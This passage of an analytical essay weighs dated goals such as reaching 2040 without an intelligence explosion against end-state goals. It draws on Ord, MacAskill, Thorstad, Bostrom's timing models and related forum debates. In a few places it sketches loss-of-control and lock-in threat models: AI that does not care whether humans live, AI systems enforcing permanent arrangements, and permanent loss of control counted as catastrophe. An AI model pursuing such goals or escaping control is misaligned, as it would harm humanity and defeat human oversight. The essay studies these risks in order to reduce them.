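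End-state goals try to describe that position directly. The best known is existential security, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines in his book *The Precipice* (2020) as a place where existential risk is low and stays low. *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his arithmetic. If the risk stayed at 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, about 5% of the time it has existed so far. If the risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, the chance of never having an existential catastrophe would be above 90%. Ord thinks of total risk as a budget that humanity has to spread over its entire future.

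He also distinguishes preserving humanity's potential from protecting it. Preserving it is like fighting the latest fire, while protecting it is like building safeguards so that fire never again poses a serious threat. Work toward a dated goal is nearly all preservation. Suppose a foundation could start paying this year for an international inspectorate that would need until 2039 to train its staff and win governments' trust. A funder who cared only about reaching 2040 would count just one year of inspections. For existential security, though, it could be one of the best grants available, since the inspectorate might lower the risk in every later decade.

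Cotton-Barratt's own end-state goal is what he calls the basin of good reflective governance. A society is in the basin if it makes decisions well enough to eventually reach something great. It would tend to stay there because people who decide things well want their successors to decide at least as well. But a bad state could be just as stable, such as rule by a thoughtful dictator who had missed something important about what makes life valuable.

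Cotton-Barratt worries that people who tried to set up good reflective governance now would leave out something essential, because nobody knows everything it requires. He thinks it is too early for plans that would take the world into the basin within the planning horizon. For now he would rather encourage truth-seeking and cooperation, build tools that help with them, and study what good reflective governance would look like. Someone who shares his goal might spend this year building AI tools that help voters check politicians' claims. That work would probably do little to stop an intelligence explosion before 2040.

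His caution also supports the dated goal. If nobody should try to reach the lasting state before the 2040s, then the main jobs until then are to avoid disasters and to improve the background conditions. A dated goal covers the first job reasonably well.

MacAskill's version is viatopia, which he defines in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) as a halfway stage from which society is likely to reach a future close to the best possible one, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be. He compares it to high ground that people lost in the wilderness should climb for a better view, even if they don't know where they will go next. His provisional list of requirements includes very low catastrophic risk, the ability to avoid war, material abundance and ways of debating in which better arguments win over time. He contrasts viatopia with designing a utopia, which he thinks each generation gets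 wrong, and with solving the most urgent problems one by one. He objects to the piecemeal approach because he expects many huge problems to arrive at once during the transition to superintelligence, when people will need some way to choose among them.

MacAskill's goal also justifies work unrelated to surviving until 2040. He and Assadi suggest adding clauses to major treaties that require governments to reapprove them after some years, and campaigning for a temporary ban on claiming resources in space. These measures would do little to prevent an intelligence explosion, but they could matter a great deal if the alternative were a bad arrangement that nobody could change.

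Viatopia's weakness is that it is hard to tell whether anyone is getting closer to it. According to a summary of the *Better Futures* essays, MacAskill himself says the strongest argument against aiming beyond survival is that it is much less clear how to make progress. People in 2040 will know whether they are alive and free, but they may not know whether they are on track for a near-best future. A funder trying to estimate in 2026 how much a grant would help has even less evidence.

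### The argument against Maxipok

MacAskill and Assadi argue that people who care about the far future should not make reducing existential risk their sole priority. They say that this priority, known as Maxipok, makes sense if almost all futures are either nearly worthless or extremely good, and if nothing people do can put the world in between. They call this assumption Dichotomy and consider several possible reasons for believing it.

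One objection is that any decent society that survives might keep improving until it was close to the best possible. A reply uses the example of an immortal dictator, who might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded by them.

Another argument for Maxipok is that value might have a ceiling low enough for most surviving societies to come near it. A future with a hundred billion happy, free people on an unspoiled Earth seems already close to that ceiling, since by common sense nobody should accept a 99.9% risk of extinction for a 0.1% chance of something even better. But there seems to be no limit to how bad suffering can make a future. Ten times as many people in torment seems about ten times as bad, so terrible futures would differ enormously from one another, and making one of them less terrible could be very important. The worst futures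 could also be so much worse than the best are good that even a tiny chance of them would make humanity's survival bad in expectation, which would be a reason to reject Maxipok.

A defender of Dichotomy could also argue that the best use of matter and energy is more than a thousand times better than nearly any other likely use, which would make every future without it almost worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, which suggests that the best experiences are far better than ordinary ones. But the perceived strength of light and sound grows only with the logarithm of the stimulus, which suggests the opposite.

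Even if the best use is that much better, different groups could divide the resources. If people who used them in the best way controlled 30% of the stars, the future would be worth about 30% of the maximum, and raising their share to 31% would improve it without preventing any catastrophe. This is the most convincing part of the argument because it holds whatever is true about the best use.

The remaining defence of Maxipok is that the effects of everything short of extinction eventually fade, including those of world wars and dictatorships. MacAskill and Assadi think advanced AI could change this. An AI system enforcing a constitution could copy itself exactly, keep backups and check them to make sure its goals hadn't drifted. Groups that settled other star systems might be able to hold those systems indefinitely, even against much stronger attackers. They think lock-in of some kind this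 century is at least as likely as extinction. Earlier events could also decide who benefits from lock-in. A dictator who was secure for only ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, and could get AGI during those twenty.

They conclude that people should work on "grand challenges", a term from their shorter version, Forethought's *Against Maxipok*. These are events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the whole future by at least 0.1%, whether or not those decisions change the risk of catastrophe.

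Readers of *Against Maxipok* on the Effective Altruism Forum raised several objections. One reader argued that Maxipok is a rule of thumb, so it should be judged by whether people would do better following another rule, and a few cases where Maxipok fails don't show that they would. The same reader suggested that most kinds of lock-in that took the world away from the best futures would leave it with less than 10% of its potential value, so they would count as existential catastrophes and Maxipok would already cover them.

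Another reader pointed out that Maxipok is easier to coordinate around. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but they are unlikely to agree on which values to make permanent. This is the best argument for dated goals in the debate, because countries could sign a treaty to keep everyone alive until 2040 without agreeing on what 2100 should look like.

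The dated goal also gives clearer guidance than Maxipok. As a reader of the shorter version complained, Maxipok doesn't settle whether to slow AI down or to press on and solve alignment before someone reckless builds a dangerous system. Ruling out an explosion before 2040 means slowing down, though this guidance only helps if slowing down is the right choice.

### A world government that lowers risk

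MacAskill and Assadi's main example is a choice about world government. In it, terrorists can make bioweapons that could kill everyone, and the risk that this happens this century is 1%. A strong world government would cut the risk to zero, but it would also make authoritarian control permanent and reduce moral and cultural diversity, which would lower the value of civilisation by 5% at every later time.

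They split the effect of any action into two parts. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if people avoid it, with *b* for the baseline and *x* for the action. The gain from acting is then

(*P*ₓ − *P*_b) × *K*_b + *P*ₓ × (*K*ₓ − *K*_b).

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain or loss from changing what survivors get. If the future is worth 100 without the government, the first term is 0.01 × 100, or 1, and the second is 1 × (95 − 100), or −5. Forming the government makes the future worse by 4 points overall, but someone following Maxipok would form it.

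People with a dated goal will make the same mistake as people following Maxipok unless the goal's clause about harmful regimes covers the world government. That government is hard to reverse, but it is only somewhat authoritarian, and a 5% loss is mild compared with what most people think of as entrenched tyranny.

If it does count, they will reject the government. That is correct when the risk of extinction is 1%, but they will also reject it when the risk is 40%, because the goal treats a harmful regime as a complete failure, just like extinction. They would then accept a 40% chance that everyone dies to avoid a 5% loss. With these numbers, the government is worth having whenever it removes more than five percentage points of risk. A clause that only sorts regimes into acceptable and harmful can't reflect this tradeoff, wherever people draw the line.

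The obvious fix is to score regimes by how bad they are, so that this one would count as 5% of a failure and a brutal world dictatorship as nearly a full failure. But people would then have to agree on how bad each kind of regime is, and choosing a date was attractive partly because it avoided such arguments. Such a score, like the clause itself, might suit a foundation but not a treaty.

The clause also doesn't cover harmful, permanent arrangements that aren't regimes. For example, several elected governments might agree by 2039 to divide up space among themselves forever, or might deny legal protection to AI systems that can suffer. But both main lock-in mechanisms that MacAskill and Assadi describe depend on AGI or would probably follow soon after it. Voters in 2045 could in practice abandon a treaty if no AI could enforce it indefinitely. So if slowing AI down also delays AGI, it prevents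 a good deal of lock-in without the goal having to mention it. MacAskill and Assadi list changing the timing of AGI among the things people could do.

### If the danger continues after 2040

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad asks how much it is worth to survive a dangerous period if the next one is just as dangerous. He starts from a simple model of Ord's, in which every century of human life has the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries, and at 0.1% it is worth nearly a thousand.

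Suppose an action cuts this century's extinction risk, *r*, by a fraction *f* and leaves later risk unchanged. It prevents extinction with probability *f* × *r*. When it does, people gain the rest of this century and whatever comes after it, worth *v*/*r* on average, where *v* is the value of one century. The *r*s cancel, so the action is worth *f* × *v*. Eliminating this century's risk is therefore worth only one century, and eliminating risk for *N* centuries is worth *N* centuries.

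The same holds for years. If people removed every risk of extinction until 2040 and the risk then permanently returned to its old level, humanity would survive fourteen years longer on average. For eight billion people that is 112 billion years of life, which any government should welcome. But it is tiny compared with the value of the whole future, which people usually have in mind when they say preventing extinction matters more than anything else.

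The result changes if the danger is temporary. The time-of-perils hypothesis, which takes its name from a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan's, is that existential risk is high now but will drop to a low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. Thorstad supposes that the dangerous period lasts *N* centuries, and that a world that survives it is worth *V*_safe. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth

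*f* × *v* × [1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *V*_safe.

The first term cannot exceed one century. The second, which is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of being safe, can be very large. The table gives some of Thorstad's results, in centuries, for an action that cuts this century's risk from 20% to 18%.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
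|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad explains the pattern with the example of a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend and a long life follows, it makes sense to spend a lot on surviving the weekend. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

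For a dated goal, this means the value of reaching 2040 depends mostly on what the world is like then. Suppose a world that reaches 2040 has a 10% chance of being secure, in which case it lasts another 10,000 years on average, and a 90% chance of still being in danger, in which case it lasts another ten. On average, it lasts about 1,009 years. A campaign that raises the chance of reaching 2040 from 40% to 42% therefore adds about 20 years. Suppose an institute instead leaves that chance at 40% but raises the chance that a world reaching 2040 is secure, from 10% to 15%. The institute adds about 200 years, ten times as much as the campaign, but scores zero under the dated goal.

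These numbers are invented, and other numbers would favour the campaign. But each kind of work multiplies the value of the other, so judging projects only by whether they help us reach the date will be badly wrong whenever they differ in their effects on the years after it. If there were no chance of security after 2040, the campaign would add about ten weeks.

Thorstad doubts that risk will fall far enough. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, for instance by becoming more united. But a country with 5% of the world's population already bears about 5% of the harm from extinction, so merging all countries into one would make survival at most twenty times more important to decision-makers. Thorstad thinks risk would have to fall by orders of magnitude more than unity could explain.

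Leopold Aschenbrenner gives an economic reason for optimism that Thorstad takes more seriously. In Aschenbrenner's model, consumption creates risk and spending on safety reduces it. As people get richer, they care less about extra consumption and more about staying alive, so they move workers and research into safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad objects that the worst risks come from new technology, not from consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too, since a machine built to deflect asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it.

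Anyone with an end-state goal needs to answer these doubts, because existential security requires the steep fall in risk that Thorstad finds unlikely. Someone who shares his doubts can still adopt a dated goal, but should count complete success as worth about fourteen years.

The largest gap in Thorstad's argument is AI, which he mentions only in a footnote as something that might end the time of perils. A commenter on Riley Harris's summary of the paper objected that AI is the main reason most people believe in a time of perils. A longer reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, argues that people face the danger from superintelligence once, not every century. If they survive the transition, that danger is over, and a benign superintelligence might deal with other dangers too. This makes a short dangerous period much more plausible.

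*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that even if Thorstad's reasoning makes preventing extinction a hundred times less valuable, the value is still immense because so many people could exist in the future. That may be a good answer to someone deciding between existential risk and global poverty, but it doesn't help anyone choose between the campaign and the institute, since a larger future raises the value of both.

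### If nobody can make superintelligence safe

Some people argue that if superintelligence is a single test, the important thing is to pass it, and the year it comes is nearly irrelevant. They say that nobody knows how to build something smarter than humans without endangering everyone, and that this will be as true in twenty years as in five unless somebody solves the problem. On this view, it is enough to know that superintelligence will probably arrive within the lifetime of people alive today, and that they can start work on safety now.

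They are right that a later date does not by itself make superintelligence safe. Suppose the chance of passing the test is 50% today and will still be 50% in 2040. Alexander's guesses about bioweapons, nuclear weapons and social decline imply about a 7% chance of some other disaster before then, so waiting would lower the overall chance of a good outcome from 50% to 46.5%. But if the work people do while they wait raises the chance of passing to 80%, the overall chance rises to about 74%. The best reply to the objection is therefore that the year matters because of the work people can do before it.

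The date also affects which work is worth starting. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 should probably improve the safety methods that companies already use, while someone who expects it in 2045 can spend ten years on basic theory. Some people hope that gene editing or brain implants could eventually produce people intelligent enough to solve alignment, but a gene-edited child born in 2030 would still be too young to do this research in 2040. Anyone who thinks alignment is beyond today's researchers has a good reason to want a much later date, or a conditional goal with no date.

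### A task with no end date

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, criticises the habit of asking about timelines because it suggests that humanity will either secure a safe future or fail to at one critical moment. He expects AI safety to be a never-ending struggle, carried out mostly by institutions.

Casper argues that if AI becomes powerful and humanity survives it, either one coalition will control it worldwide or it will spread. He thinks it will spread, as earlier technologies did, and that some of its developers will then be malicious or reckless. Technical methods can't prevent harm from people who don't use them. He compares this with nuclear technology, where engineers can reliably make a reactor produce energy and a bomb destroy a city, but the danger of nuclear war continues because of the institutions that control the weapons. He wants the field to concentrate on government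 capacity, transparency, accountability, and disaster preparation.

If he is right, nobody will be able to stop in 2040, and work that helps only until then will have had the wrong aim. His priorities are close to Ord's idea of protecting humanity's potential, although he doesn't expect the world to reach a place of safety.

One weakness of the nuclear comparison is that bombs don't have goals. Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment, replied to Casper that institutions are necessary but so is alignment. Without alignment, he argued, more and more people would get hold of a profitable recipe for building powerful systems that don't care whether humans live. Casper answered that people are probably good enough at alignment already. Lifland would disagree, since he doesn't think anyone is a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence. If Lifland is right, people have to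 solve at least one technical problem before anyone builds superintelligence, and extra years before then are valuable.

Another commenter thinks the struggle will last a few decades at most, after which far more intelligent successors will be in charge and will find today's coordination problems easy to solve. This is a poor reason for choosing 2040 because it assumes that the handover goes well, and ensuring that is most of the task.

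The best reply to Casper is that a permanent task can still be divided into stages with dates. Governments need time to hire inspectors, pass laws and learn how to use them, and an intelligence explosion in 2029 would come before most of that was done. If the world reaches 2040, people can choose another year, such as 2055. But the people working toward each date have no reason to care what they leave to the next group, and could use up the trust and goodwill that group will need. The goal for 2040 should therefore require that the people alive then have the inspectors, laws and technical knowledge they will need to reach 2055.

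## Estimating the value of delay

Delaying an intelligence explosion until after 2040 can reduce the risk or only move it to a later year. Telling these apart requires estimating the risk that remains after 2040.

### Postponing a risk and removing it

Hazard makes the difference precise. It is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If *h*(*t*) is the hazard at time *t*, the chance of surviving from now until year *Y* is

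*S*(*Y*) = exp(−∫*h*(*t*)d*t*),

where the integral adds up the hazard between now and *Y*. At a steady 2% a year, the hazard adds up to 0.28 over fourteen years, so the chance of reaching 2040 is exp(−0.28), or about 76%.

Postponing a risk moves some of the hazard past *Y*. This raises the chance of surviving until *Y*, but doesn't change the chance of surviving until a later year, after the postponed hazard has passed. Removing a risk lowers the total hazard, so it raises the chance of surviving until *Y* and until every later year.

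Suppose, hypothetically, that an intelligence explosion is due in 2032 and has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the danger is over if it goes well. A delay plan moves the explosion to 2041 and changes nothing else. A safety plan leaves it in 2032 but halves the risk to 15%. The chance that humanity survives in the end is 70% with the delay plan, the same as with no plan, and 85% with the safety plan. Yet if the goal is to reach 2040 without an explosion, the delay plan succeeds and the safety plan fails.

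This undervalues delay, since people would presumably use the nine extra years to reduce the risk. If each year cuts the remaining risk by a tenth, the risk in 2041 is 30% × 0.9⁹, or 11.6%, and the delay plan gives an 88% chance of survival. The two plans break even if the nine years halve the risk, which requires cutting it by about 7.4% a year.

Waiting also leaves time for other disasters, and Alexander's guesses put their combined risk at roughly 0.5% a year. Adding that risk for nine years lowers the delay plan to about 84.5%, slightly worse than the safety plan, and raises the break-even cut to about 10.5% a year.

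| Plan | Year of the explosion | Risk when it comes | Reaches 2040 without one? | Chance of surviving in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | 2032 | 15% | No | 85% |
| Delay plan, years wasted | 2041 | 30% | Yes | 70% |
| Delay plan, risk falls by a tenth a year | 2041 | 11.6% | Yes | 88% |
| The same, with 0.5% yearly hazard from waiting | 2041 | 11.6% | Probably | 84.5% |

The comparison depends mostly on the yearly cut in risk, which nobody has measured. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) assumes that a 12-month pause would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, a cut of nearly half in one year. At that rate, the delay plan would easily be the better choice. Someone who thinks today's methods can't work on superintelligence would put the cut close to zero, and then the only benefit of the nine-year delay would be the extra years of life.

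The same numbers also show when to stop waiting. Waiting another year is worthwhile if the chance of a safe explosion rises by a larger percentage than the chance of surviving other disasters falls. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) has a similar rule for a company deciding whether to wait another month. In the invented example, the chance of a safe explosion is still rising by about 1.4% a year in 2041, against a hazard of 0.5%, so waiting is still worthwhile. The best year is about 2050, when the risk has fallen to 4.5% and the overall chance of survival is about 87%.

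### The 2022 debate about buying time

Funders have to decide how much to spend on delay and how much on safety work. When Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez considered this question in 2022, they estimated that about 80% of alignment researchers were working directly on alignment. They wanted about half of all alignment researchers to work on buying time, for example by giving AI companies concrete evidence of danger or by building tests that would make a company hold back a model.

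Their main argument was that one person who delays dangerous AI by a year gives every alignment researcher an extra year, including the few best, who they thought might be more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median. They roughly calculated that an hour of work on delay would yield between 1.5 and 5 hours of research, adjusted for quality. They assumed that alignment is hard and that AGI was 5 to 15 years away. Extra time is worth much less to someone who expects alignment to be easy.

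Wasil also posted the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, as *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (2022). A reader called Linch objected there that perhaps 300 people worked on alignment while perhaps 30,000 were trying to make AI more capable. On the face of it, slowing down the larger group is a hundred times harder than adding to the smaller group's work.

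Another reader, Emrik, replied that the number of people on the other side cancels out of the comparison, because it makes both kinds of work harder. An average member of a field of 300 does a third of a percent of its work. Someone who left research to buy time would therefore break even by delaying dangerous AI by a third of a percent of a year, or a little over a day, for each year spent trying.

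Going by Linch's figures, that day would be hard to gain. A year divided by 30,000 is about 18 minutes, so persuading one average researcher to stop making AI more capable for a year delays the field by about 18 minutes. Gaining the day would mean persuading a hundred researchers every year. Hardly anyone could do that through individual conversations, but a test or a law that held back all the leading companies for a week would gain several times as much. Linch seems right about personal persuasion, and Emrik about rules that bind whole companies. Linch also pointed out that companies would be glad to adopt a cheap alignment method but have good reason to resist being slowed down.

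Some attempts to buy time might instead speed up AI development. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought that telling people how powerful and dangerous AI will be mostly makes them want to help build it, so they can have a say in how it's used. He considered buying time one of the best things he himself could do, but was terrified of a community of 10,000 people trying it.

### Late time and early time

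Larsen and colleagues also argued that a year just before someone builds dangerous AI is worth more than a year now, because by then there will be more alignment researchers, who will know what kind of system they have to make safe and will have better AI to help them. They guessed that a year of alignment research with AI assistants might be worth 5 to 10 times as much as one in 2022.

A commenter called Mau thought the post should have gone further. If late time is so much more valuable, people shouldn't treat all delay alike. When the most careful companies slow down today, they mostly gain early time, and they may lose the lead that would have let them pause at the end. Mau preferred to prepare standards, regulation and agreements between companies that would take effect near the end.

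This is a serious difficulty for the dated goal. Suppose two treaties each postpone an explosion from 2032 to 2041. One restricts chips from 2027, slowing progress so that AI comes close to being dangerous only in 2041. The other lets companies come close to dangerous AI in 2032, then holds them there for nine years. Both treaties meet the goal of reaching 2040 without an explosion. But if a year spent close to dangerous AI is worth even five early ones, the second treaty gives alignment researchers the equivalent of 45 early years, while the first gives them nine.

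Under the late pause, the world spends nine years one step from disaster. A thief, a dishonest government or an impatient chief executive could end the pause at any time, and much more easily than under the chip treaty, where everyone would still have years of work to do. The multiplier is also a guess from 2022, and some of the help it was meant to account for has already arrived, since Claude now leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. The last year before dangerous AI still seems worth more than this one. The difference is probably large enough to justify saving some political effort for later, but not racing to the point where dangerous AI is one step away.

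### Grace's objections to slowing down

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts thought that people worried about AI had dismissed the idea of slowing it down far too quickly. In *Let’s think about slowing down AI* (2022), she lists the objections she had heard:

- Less careful countries and companies would win the race.
- Coordinating the whole world is too hard.
- Asking for slower progress would antagonise AI researchers, whose goodwill matters for safety.
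- It is futile, because everyone will probably just die a few years later.
- Too few people can be convinced that AI is dangerous.
- Humanity can't go without powerful AI until the sun swallows the Earth.
- Fast progress now may be safer than slow progress.
- Particular ways of slowing down cost more than they gain. Refusing to work on making AI more capable, for instance, means giving up good training for safety research.
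- Advanced AI would reduce other existential risks by more than it adds.
- Regulators don't understand advanced AI well enough to regulate it.

The charge of futility and the argument for speed are the objections most relevant to a dated goal. Grace answers the charge of futility by arguing that even a year or two of delay is a lot. One extra year gives the world eight billion person-years, and people need to spend only a tiny part of that time on the problem. Relations between countries change often. Like Herd, she thinks public opinion can change very fast, so a year's delay may persuade people to accept more delay. If each year gained has an even chance of leading to another, gaining one year yields two years in total on average. Grace also doubts that a year or two is the limit, because regulation and public distaste have often slowed technologies for much longer.

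This is a good answer, and it means the yearly cut in the invented example should include political progress as well as research. But politics can also get worse. A year in which the United States and China stopped talking to each other could raise the risk by more than a year of research lowered it.

Grace is less sure how to answer the argument for speed, which comes in several versions. If companies build whatever they can as soon as they can, progress may be smoother, with fewer jumps that catch people unprepared. Pushing ahead now may also use up money and chips that would otherwise cause a jump later. And if people can slow AI down only by a limited amount, it may be best to wait and do so when safety research is most useful. She finds all of these arguments plausible, but also plausibly wrong, and knows of no decisive analysis.

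The idea of a limited budget fits a company with a three-month lead quite well, because the company can use that lead only once. It fits governments less well, because although a 2027 treaty might use up their willingness to cooperate, it might also train the inspectors and build the trust that a stricter treaty would need in 2032.

### Bostrom's case for a short delay

All these estimates assume that waiting does little harm unless civilisation collapses. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objects that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and that superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. The patient could wait for a better surgeon but might die first.

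Bostrom takes a person-affecting standpoint here, which considers only the interests of people who already exist, although his Maxipok rule gives great weight to future generations. He leaves the impersonal standpoint, which includes everyone who might ever live, for later work, and he doesn't claim that the person-affecting view is a complete account of ethics.

He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence lowered their yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching gives them more years on average if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. By this test, any risk below about 97% is acceptable. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

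His main model allows for waiting. It has four inputs: the yearly chance of dying before the launch (1 in 40), the chance afterwards (1 in 1,400), the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened immediately, and the rate at which safety work lowers that risk. If *p*(*t*) is the risk after waiting *t* years, a person's expected remaining life is

40 × (1 − e^(−*t*/40)) + 1,400 × e^(−*t*/40) × (1 − *p*(*t*)).

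The first term is the time the person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years.

If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best delay in the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is 8.1 months when the risk starts at 20% and 9.4 years when it starts at 50%. In both cases, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. Waiting another year would then cut the risk by about two percentage points, but a similar share of people would die of other causes before the launch and lose the chance of a long life.

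The best delay is shorter when safety progress is very fast or very slow. With a starting risk of 50%, the best delay is 3.9 years if the risk falls by half each year, because the risk soon becomes small. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately, because waiting reduces the risk so little.

On this measure, the best delay for the invented explosion of 2032 is four and a half years, assuming a 30% risk that falls by a tenth each year. That delay gives people 1,022 more years of life on average, compared with 980 for an immediate launch and 996 for waiting until 2041. In Bostrom's model, a nine-year delay is therefore slightly better than none, but worse than one half as long. The safety plan, which halves the risk without any delay, gives 1,190 years.

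People of different ages would also want different launch dates. By the same formula, someone with eight years left to live would launch immediately, in 2032, while someone with sixty years left would wait until about 2040. Bostrom notes that old, sick and poor people have less to lose from an early launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off tends to shorten the best delay.

### Moving quickly, then pausing

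In a more detailed version, Bostrom separates the time before anyone can build AGI from a deliberate pause afterwards. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of the pause, when researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. The best pause then lasts 1.3 years, whether the risk starts at 20% or 50%.

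If safety research is slower before AGI than during a pause after reaching it, it can be best to reach AGI sooner. Suppose AGI is five years away, safety work lowers the risk by only 5% a year until then, and the risk starts at 20%. If people could choose, they would do best to reach AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed. Bostrom's advice, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to move quickly towards AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

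This is nearly the most extreme form of the argument for late time, and it conflicts directly with the dated goal. It also depends on people stopping at the harbour. Companies that had spent years racing there would have to pause just when launching was most profitable. Bostrom admits that nobody controls the timing. He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. For example, it could come too early and make people unwilling to pause again, push research into secret or military projects, or become permanent. He says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

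Bostrom's version with safety tests is more useful for choosing between a dated goal and a conditional one. In it, researchers don't know how dangerous the system is, but they test it from time to time and update their estimates. In one scenario, the average pause is 1.4 years if the true risk is 1% when the pause begins, and 8.9 years if it is 99%. He concludes that people should choose a policy that responds to evidence rather than a launch date. This supports a conditional goal, if decision-makers would act on a failed test.

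### Replies to Bostrom

Critics mostly attacked the paper's standpoint. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. His reading fits the advice to reach AGI quickly, but is less fair to the main model, in which a 50% risk can justify waiting more than nine years.

In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the model leaves out much of what existing people want, such as happy lives for their children and for the world not to end. He compared counting only their own years of life to deciding on surgery without asking the patient. Bostrom replied that people also want their parents to live, which favours an earlier launch, and that a preference for the world not to end belongs in the impersonal analysis he had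 set aside.

This reply is weak. If a woman of 70 would rather die at 85 than take a 19% risk of ending humanity, a person-affecting view can count her preference because she exists now.

Habryka argued that the standpoint determines the answer in advance, because anyone who assumes that only the present generation matters, and that only AI can make it nearly immortal, will conclude that this generation should gamble almost everything on AI. He added that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to stake humanity's survival on very slim chances of living forever. Bostrom answered that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing everyone who might ever live. Habryka agreed that governments care less about future people, but said this is very different from not minding if humanity dies out.

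Another commenter doubted that most people mind so much, citing a survey by Schubert and colleagues. Participants did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. This result gives Bostrom some support, but it doesn't show that people would accept a one-in-five chance of extinction in exchange for longer lives.

Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can also stand for the expected share of people who die in the launch, which creates another problem for the simple model. Under the model, killing 97% of everyone alive would then be worthwhile if the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, since 3% of 1,400 is 42, which is more than 40. Hardly anyone would accept that. Adding up years of life is a reasonable way to compare medical treatments, but it ignores how the years are shared out, which matters a great deal here.

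The harm he describes remains despite the critics' objections. If a safe launch was possible in 2032 and the world waited until 2041, about 560 million people would die in the meantime, and many of them might have lived. People who want to reach 2040 without an intelligence explosion should count those deaths against delay, even if they still think delay is worthwhile.

### When future generations count

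From the impersonal standpoint, the hazard that matters most while people wait is the chance of an existential catastrophe, because ordinary deaths, though terrible, don't end humanity. That chance is far below the 2.5% a year in Bostrom's main model. In a footnote, Bostrom says his 2003 work showed that even very long delays can be best from this standpoint if they lower existential risk. He also describes a 2021 model by Binder, in which people should stop waiting when the proportional rate of safety improvement falls to the background hazard. This rule gave 2050 in the invented example.

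The table applies the rule to a 30% risk in 2032. One column assumes that safety work cuts the risk by a tenth every year. The other uses Bostrom's scenario in which the risk falls fast at first and then more and more slowly. The top row counts only the lifespans of people alive now, and the other rows count only humanity's survival.

| Yearly hazard while waiting | Risk falls by a tenth every year | Risk falls fast, then slowly |
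|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (ordinary deaths) | Wait 4.5 years, launch at 19% risk | Wait 1.3 years, launch at 16% risk |
| 0.5% (existential catastrophe) | Wait 18 years, launch at 4.5% risk | Wait 6.3 years, launch at 12% risk |
| 0.1% (existential catastrophe) | Wait 33 years, launch at 0.9% risk | Wait 53 years, launch at 4.7% risk |

Counting future generations lengthens the wait in every case, but by very different amounts. With a hazard of 0.1%, even the slow progress of later decades is worth waiting for. With a hazard of 0.5%, people should accept a 12% risk of catastrophe in 2038, because the remaining work goes too slowly to justify the danger of waiting longer. Waiting longer would make sense if people could make it safer, for instance by preventing pandemics. Halving the hazard to 0.25% would make it worth waiting about another 5 years in the same scenario.

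A date chosen today can't allow for any of this. Two governments that both put the hazard at 0.5% would want to stop waiting in 2038 if safety research slowed down, and in 2050 if it kept its pace. A treaty that expired in 2040 would last two years too long in the first case and end ten years too early in the second.

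## Models of deadlines for developers and rival states

These calculations treat waiting as the choice of a single decision-maker, but a company or country that waits may fall behind its rivals. Several recent models include this competitive pressure and help to assess whether anyone could wait until 2040.

### One developer with a ceiling and a deadline

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan models a company whose regulator has promised both a ceiling on the hazard of catastrophe in any month and a deadline. The deadline requires the company to reach each level of capability no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a foreign rival would need about a year to catch up.

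The model starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI beats top experts at nearly every mental task. At full speed, this takes 18 months. The company divides its computing power, which doubles every six months, among its customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. Catastrophe means permanently losing control of AI.

Gan separates two kinds of hazard. State hazard comes from running a model at its present level of capability, so it adds up with every month of use. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger model that nobody understands yet. It depends on how far capability advances, not on how long the advance takes. Gan compares them to the dangers of a high mountain, where each day brings cold and thin air and each stretch of the climb brings a chance of falling. The total hazard at any moment is

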